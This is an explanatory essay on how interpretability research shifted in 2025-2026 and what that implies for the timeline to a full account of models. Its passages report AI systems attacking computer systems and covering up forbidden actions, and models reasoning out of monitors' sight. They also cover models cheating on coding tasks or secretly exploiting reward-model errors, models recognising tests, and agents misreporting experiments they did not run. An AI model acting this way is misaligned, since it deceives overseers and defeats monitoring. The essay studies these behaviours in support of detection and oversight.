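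The researchers changed course partly out of urgency. They want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they especially value results within two to five years because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive that soon. But they also changed course because they doubt that long projects without intermediate tests make much progress, and they say they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

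### Anthropic turns to work that pays off sooner

Anthropic kept working on ambitious interpretability for longer. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also started studying models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

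One reason was that developers could learn less than before from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a person or another model can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the important steps appear in the text. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

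These findings don't show that either model could plan sabotage silently. But Anthropic's low-risk claim in August depended heavily on evidence that its models were bad at reasoning without writing out their steps. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, developers need another way to see what a model is considering, and activations are the obvious place to look.

The team also had incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In October 2026, Anthropic's alignment team published further examples of unintended actions from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. Explaining one act correctly doesn't require a full account of the model, and neither does the reliable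 detection that monitoring needs.

Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

### Turning activations into sentences

One of the team's newer tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser ($AV$), reads an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor ($AR$), sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training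 reduces the error

$$L = \lVert h - AR(AV(h)) \rVert^2$$

Unlike an SAE, an NLA isn't limited to a fixed dictionary and can use any words it likes.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60–80% after further training.

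NLAs have already helped researchers find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

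They also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affected the model's output. They repeated the rhyming experiment, in which Claude plans to end a line with "rabbit", and edited the description to refer to a mouse instead. They converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description of the plan was roughly right, though a more complete description might have worked more often.

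Individual sentences are less trustworthy. One description of the rhyming prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Readers can't check a claim about what the model believes as easily as a claim about the prompt. The researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm them by other means.

Numbers from NLAs need similar care. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The difference is informative, but the 26% isn't an estimate of how often Claude thinks it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole response if any description mentioned a test, so sampling more would probably have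 given a higher figure. In a test of whether Claude would use blackmail, the method found less awareness of being tested than Claude had openly expressed.

Even an accurate NLA describes only what an activation contains, not how the model computed it, and it misses 20–40% of the variance. It also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per description, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer would take three million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

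### Reading the words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words instead of a description. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

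$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a tiny change to the activation at token $t$ would affect the last layer's activation at $t'$, which is the same token or a later one. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts. They then multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and use the model's final step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

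The averaging separates words the model is generally ready to use from words that happen to follow in one text. In an invented example, a change in one direction raises the score of "fraud" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the others, for an average of 1. A change in a second direction raises it by 20, but only in one context in 1,000, for an average of 0.02. The lens therefore links the first direction to "fraud" and gives the second almost no weight.

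The directions the lens finds seem to matter for reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning inside the network. They compare these representations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into this kind of analysis after the fact.

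If a model had to use this workspace for any complicated hidden plan, a monitor might be able to read the plan even when the model didn't write it down. The first tests are encouraging. In one, the researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks to write a function that checks credit card numbers. As the model began its reply, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". On the original model, it listed ordinary words such as "code" and "request". The researchers also tested the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which secretly exploits errors in reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in a normal version of the model.

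However, the researchers knew which words to count. In the coding test, the suspicious words also appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before it learned to cheat in practice. A monitor based on those words might therefore flag a model that knows about cheating but doesn't do it.

The lens also misses many things. It assigns a direction only to concepts that are single tokens, although extensions can cover some phrases. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it still detects only what the model could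 readily put into words.

### Will Anthropic meet its 2027 goal?

Anthropic hasn't shown that it can reliably detect most model problems. It has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means by the start of that year, or almost 13 months if it means by the end.

The company is closest to the goal for problems that people can name and collect examples of. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Anthropic had shown that probes work on frontier models for serious risks, such as requests for help with bioweapons or cybercrime. These probes look for dangerous requests rather than a model's own aims, and Nanda said people hadn't yet had much opportunity to try to defeat them.

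Results on hidden aims are much weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to audit the model from the 2025 game without access to its training data. The agent found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't help. They had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected the habits.

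Repeating the audit might help. If each attempt independently had a 12–15% chance of success, ten attempts would find the motivation at least once 72–80% of the time. But most of the ten reports would still miss it, and a developer who didn't know the answer would have to work out which one to believe. The test also covered only one model with one planted aim, so it provides little evidence about what share of real problems Anthropic would find. METR's October review also raised doubts about this. Lindsey still describes activation-based monitoring as something researchers urgently need to improve, evaluate and deploy.

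On this evidence, Anthropic will miss the goal if the deadline is the start of 2027, and meeting it by the end of 2027 looks ambitious. The evidence doesn't refute Amodei's longer forecast, which has between three and nine years left.

### Disappointment with SAEs, or urgency?

SAE results directly caused DeepMind's decision in March 2025. They were also one of several reasons for its wider change in December, along with the difficulty of studying agents and the new behaviours it could investigate.

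At Anthropic, urgency seems to have mattered more. Lindsey first gives reasons related to safety needs, including models that reveal less in writing and incidents that need explaining. The timing also suggests this, since the team published its first large attribution graphs in the same month as DeepMind's negative results and kept developing the graphs afterwards. The team's priorities changed later, as models became more capable.

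The two causes are hard to separate completely. If SAEs had produced a reliable dictionary, Anthropic could have used it for monitoring and investigations, so its long-term work would have met its immediate needs. The faults of SAEs also influenced which tools it built. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs are meant to avoid problems such as the gaps in what SAEs cover and the difficulty of interpreting features. So urgency probably explains most of the change in goals, and disappointment with SAEs helps explain the change in methods.

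We can't infer from either team's move how long it thinks a full account would take. A team that expects to need ten years has good reason to keep going if it thinks dangerous systems are 15 years away. If it later decides they are three years away, it should switch to faster work, even though its ten-year estimate hasn't changed. Outsiders who saw only the switch might wrongly conclude that the team had become more pessimistic about understanding models.

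A change of priorities can still cause a delay, because it leaves fewer people to do the long-term work. But the field still had many researchers in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers worked on reverse engineering, 50–100 on sparse coding, the area that includes SAEs, and 30–60 on pragmatic interpretability, although some people appear under more than one heading.

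Those estimates came before Anthropic announced its change, and companies can do both kinds of work. Goodfire, where Cammarata and the main parameter-decomposition researchers work, is still pursuing ambitious methods. But Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire also agreed in November 2026 to place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

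## How far should the failure of one tool move a forecast?

Since research teams' plans are a poor guide to timelines, a forecaster has to weigh the arguments directly. People who think the setbacks of SAEs put a full account further off reason roughly like this:

1. SAEs were the leading attempt to break language models into readable parts, and researchers put a great deal of work into them.
2. They didn't lead to a full account of any language model, and simpler methods beat them on most practical tasks.
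3. The obstacles that stopped SAEs also face every other method.
4. Other methods will therefore probably fail too, or take much longer than people had hoped.

People who think the field has only retired one tool reason differently:

1. The tests covered one way of decomposing a model, and most of them measured something other than a full account.
2. Other methods don't share the main faults of SAEs, and they are improving.
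3. A forecast should therefore fall only as far as it had depended on SAEs.

Both sides accept that SAEs fell short, but they disagree about whether the cause was SAEs or the models that SAEs were supposed to explain.

### Do the same obstacles face every method?

DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists reasons for thinking near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach. A model may spread a concept over several layers (cross-layer superposition), so studying one layer at a time reveals only a piece of it. When a part is removed, other parts can compensate (self-repair), which makes it hard to learn what the removed part did. On long tasks, a model's behaviour also depends on randomly sampled words, earlier turns of the conversation and the results of outside tools, which adds a lot of complexity. The list also includes the reconstruction error of learned dictionaries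 such as sparse autoencoders, and the cost of models built to be readable.

The team thinks its lessons from SAEs probably apply to transcoders and crosscoders too. It also suspects that the field's successes came from the most orderly part of what networks do and explain almost none of the "long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". If so, researchers using any method would explain the orderly part quickly and then make slower progress.

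Some of these obstacles are not general enough to support the argument. Analysing neurons directly leaves no reconstruction error. Parameter decomposition tests many combinations of removals, so it should expose a backup that takes over when only one part is removed. In toy networks, it has also recovered mechanisms that span layers. Long tasks are hard for every method, but a good explanation of the weights would at least not have to be redone for every token.

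A forecaster might also count the same bad news twice. Self-repair and long tasks would be obstacles even if SAEs had beaten every linear probe, so a forecaster who had already allowed for them shouldn't lower the forecast again because of an SAE result. SAEs do provide evidence about the long tail, however, because larger dictionaries keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones left as error.

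### Is a model too complex for this kind of explanation?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They compare it to forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Scientists usually study complex systems through higher-level patterns instead. Hendrycks and Hiscott also say the assumption that AI reasoning follows specific processes a person could grasp is "just that: an assumption."

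Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. Reducing the model to a paragraph would mean compressing it by at least a billion to one. If a description that short captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. So short a description must leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

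This is a good argument against an explanation that one person could hold in mind at once. But a full account could be like a huge reference work that people search when they have a question. A commenter on a later essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI objected that, to be sure of a single answer, the reader would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. So size remains a serious problem for a full account, though much less of one for explaining a single output.

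Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointments. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance.

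Several failures are stronger evidence against a research programme than one. But these methods had different aims, and saliency maps were never meant to list a model's parts. Some of the failures also had a common cause. Researchers believed an attractive explanation before running a control that could have refuted it. The same kind of control, with random weights, later showed the weakness of SAE labels.

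A result from later in 2025 undercuts the essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Researchers used a steering vector to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behaving well partly because it recognised tests. But that success fits representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. In this approach, researchers find and change broad patterns across many neurons without tracing the mechanism underneath. Hendrycks and Hiscott's scepticism has held up best when applied to a full account of that mechanism.

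Christopher Potts of Stanford University disagrees that a full account is impossible in principle. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. Researchers do have far better access to a network than to a brain, but the procedures that training produces could still be as complicated as anything in biology. Potts also conceded that he had no safety success to cite. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it, as far as the public knows, without finding a circuit.

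### The case for carrying on

Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after DeepMind's team announced its change of strategy. He compares understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer can find a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each experiment reveals little, and the results together may suggest the wrong explanation. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks researchers will need something similar to tell whether a model is scheming, because its outward behaviour may fit several explanations. He also expects real understanding to hold up better than a fix that works for unknown reasons when people change how they build AI.

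Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the neurons. OpenAI's sparse models use about six channels and neurons for tasks he considers roughly as complex. The comparison favors the newer work, as he partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing model.

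Gao writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can think of. One of these tests replaces a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checks whether the model still works. In October 2026, Goodfire's researchers passed a much weaker version, for one neuron at a time and mainly for strong activations. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018), which would teach researchers how to attempt GPT-2. He gives no dates and says that full understanding "might not even be possible". He argues that the attempt is worth making, which is compatible with expecting it to take a long time.

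Another objection to DeepMind's strategy is that it could delay a breakthrough. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them, and could pursue only ideas that would prove useful within ten years. The team had already answered a similar objection in the post. They agreed that undirected research may well produce the biggest discoveries and that part of the field should do it, but argued that researchers enjoy it so much that there is probably too much of it already. Neither side has data on this. If the commenter is right, the retreat from SAEs could delay an understanding of frontier models more than the failure of SAEs did.

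### A toy forecast

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a full account is possible only if a model's computation divides into parts that people can describe, and that a forecaster gives this premise a probability of 0.6. There are three routes to a full account: learned dictionaries, neurons and weights. If the premise holds, each route has a 0.3 chance of succeeding within ten years, independently of the others. If it doesn't, they all fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is

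$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.7^3) \approx 0.39$$

If the dictionary route fails for reasons that would have stopped it whether or not the premise was true, the premise keeps its probability and two routes remain. The total falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 31%.

If the forecaster knows only that the route failed, the premise becomes less likely too, because a false premise guarantees failure and a true one doesn't. Bayes's rule gives

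$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 1} \approx 0.51$$

and the total falls to about 26%. A forecaster who thinks the tests reveal something much worse about the premise might cut it to 0.3, for a total of 15%. One who thinks the failure taught researchers how to improve another route might leave the premise at 0.6 and raise that route's chance to 0.5. The total is then 39% again.

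The last column of the table converts these probabilities into time. It assumes that, if the premise holds, each remaining route's chance of success stays the same from year to year until it succeeds.

| What the forecaster concludes | Premise | Full account within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 60% | 39% | 10 |
| Dictionaries failed for reasons of their own | 60% | 31% | 15 |
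| Dictionaries failed, cause unknown | 51% | 26% | 21 |
| The tests are strong evidence against the premise | 30% | 15% | Never |
| Dictionaries failed, but the lesson improved another route | 60% | 39% | 10 |

So the same failure can cause no delay, a delay of five or eleven years, or a permanent drop in the chance of success. These figures are not estimates. Real routes also aren't independent. Attribution graphs, for example, mostly rely on learned dictionaries, so they count as a fourth route only if researchers build them from neurons.

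Researchers know quite a lot about why SAEs failed, which favours 31% over 26%. Absorption and bad labels, for example, are faults of the method and aren't evidence that the model lacks describable parts.

The 15% case needs much stronger evidence. To cut the probability of the premise from 0.6 to 0.3, the results would have to be 3.5 times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. The sparse autoencoders' loss to a linear probe at spotting harmful requests is far weaker evidence than that because, as Marks argued, even a perfect list of concepts might have lost. The error that remains in larger dictionaries is better evidence against the premise, but curved features may explain some of that error.

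The optimistic case also assumes a big increase in a route's chance, from 0.3 to 0.5. Some newer methods, such as parameter decomposition, did grow out of the faults of SAEs, but no method has yet explained even a small language model completely. Cammarata's neuron findings deserve the same caution. Mowshowitz called them an important update, but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. On these numbers, a fall to about 31% fits the evidence best.

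### What happens when AI agents do the research?

The toy forecast leaves out who does the work, which is changing quickly. Interpretability involves a lot of repetitive inspection, and its tools produce more output than people can read. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* notes that the Jacobian lens (2026) alone can produce more text about a model's workings than the model itself writes. AI agents don't need to be better than experts to help inspect this output.

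In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that an AI agent can edit a model as well as inspect it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that often got stuck repeating itself on maths problems. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra traced the repetition to a direction that two layers were writing and weakened it by changing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit helped by reducing the repetition and didn't teach the model any maths. In another small model, which rarely repeated itself, the best edit raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

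Astra found the cause of a fault inside a network and confirmed it with an intervention, as interpretability researchers do. But the fault had an obvious symptom, and the models in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, that Astra had probably learned the skill from people's earlier experiments. That would matter more for problems nobody has solved before than for routine work.

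Controlled tests earlier in 2026 gave more mixed results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the best SAE feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, in dictionaries of 131,072 features, and compared their choices with features experts had already chosen. The best agent's features were nearly as good as the experts' at separating texts with the concept from texts without it (93 out of 100, against 99), but much worse at steering the model towards the concept (31 against 58). Agents often misread their own measurements. More capable models generally did better, though, and the test included GPT-5.6 Sol but not the newer Astra.

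Agents also struggled with checking in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), where they had 84 small circuits to explain. The circuits implement known programs, so the right answers were known. The best agent chose the correct role out of five for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. The stronger agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but then designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or never settled the question. The average circuit had only two components, and the agents didn't have to find the circuits themselves.

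It is harder to know whether an agent is right about a real model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers. The agent seemed competitive, but letting it design its own experiments gave no consistent advantage over showing the same model a fixed set of results. The model also appeared to have memorized at least one of the published explanations, and some of those explanations were doubtful. For example, researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a broader sample that token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

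*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a clearer benefit: agents that tested and refined their explanations did better than a single attempt at labelling. But more labour can't make up for a bad decomposition. *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 38% of the standard explanations failed when 50 SAE features were checked by hand. Better agents helped only up to a point, and there was weak evidence that the features themselves were the limit.

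Agents can work on that problem too. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude overnight to improve an SAE on artificial data with known features. The SAE's score for finding those features rose from 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Within another day, with occasional human help, it reached 0.97 and matched a linear probe. Claude had found an algorithm in a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. Work like this could shorten timelines a great deal, but Claude had a score to improve, and nobody has a score for how well an SAE finds the true features of a language model.

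Automation may therefore make checking experiments, rather than running them, the bottleneck. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have removed parts of a model when their code showed they hadn't. Other agents can check for this, but their work needs checking too. One way to get known answers to check against is to have models write small networks by hand and describe every unit, as *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* suggests. Those networks would need to resemble trained ones for the results to carry over.

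Agents may make detection more reliable without advancing a full account. An agent that Anthropic described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found the hidden goal from the company's auditing game 42% of the time, using conversation and data analysis as well as interpretability tools. In Anthropic's *AuditBench*, which has 56 models with planted behaviours, the most useful tools generated varied prompts and didn't use the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets. Some tools that gave accurate evidence on their own didn't improve the auditing agent's results, because the agent used them too little or drew the wrong conclusions.

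### Can researchers finish before the next model arrives?

New frontier models also come out while researchers are still studying older models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and its researchers were still working out 13 months later why the model gave wrong answers to suspicious users. Tan, He and colleagues used Gemma 2, from 2024, for a benchmark they published in September 2026. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 that June, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172*, and by early December Lindsey was writing about Mythos 5.2.

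A method can carry over to a new model even though findings from an old one may not hold. DeepMind's team thinks that most insights from models unlike future systems are useful mainly for showing which methods work. Whether researchers can have a full account of the frontier then depends on how long a working method takes on each new model. If it takes 18 months and a new frontier model comes out every six, researchers will be three models behind each time they finish. If agents cut the work to three months, researchers would have a full account of each model for the last three of its six months at the frontier.

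But agents also speed up model development. One of Anthropic's critics, whose list Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If AI made both interpretability and model development twice as fast, the interpretability work would take nine months, a new model would come out every three months, and researchers would still be three models behind. Automation helps researchers catch up only if it speeds up interpretability more than development. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools they need, but leaves open whether they can do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

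Either force could move a forecast about as much as the failure of SAEs. In the toy case where dictionaries failed for an unknown reason, two routes remained and the overall chance of success was 26%. If agents raised each route's chance from 0.3 to 0.5, the overall chance would rise to 38%, close to its value before the failure. If frontier models changed so fast that each route's chance fell to 0.15, the overall chance would fall to 14%.
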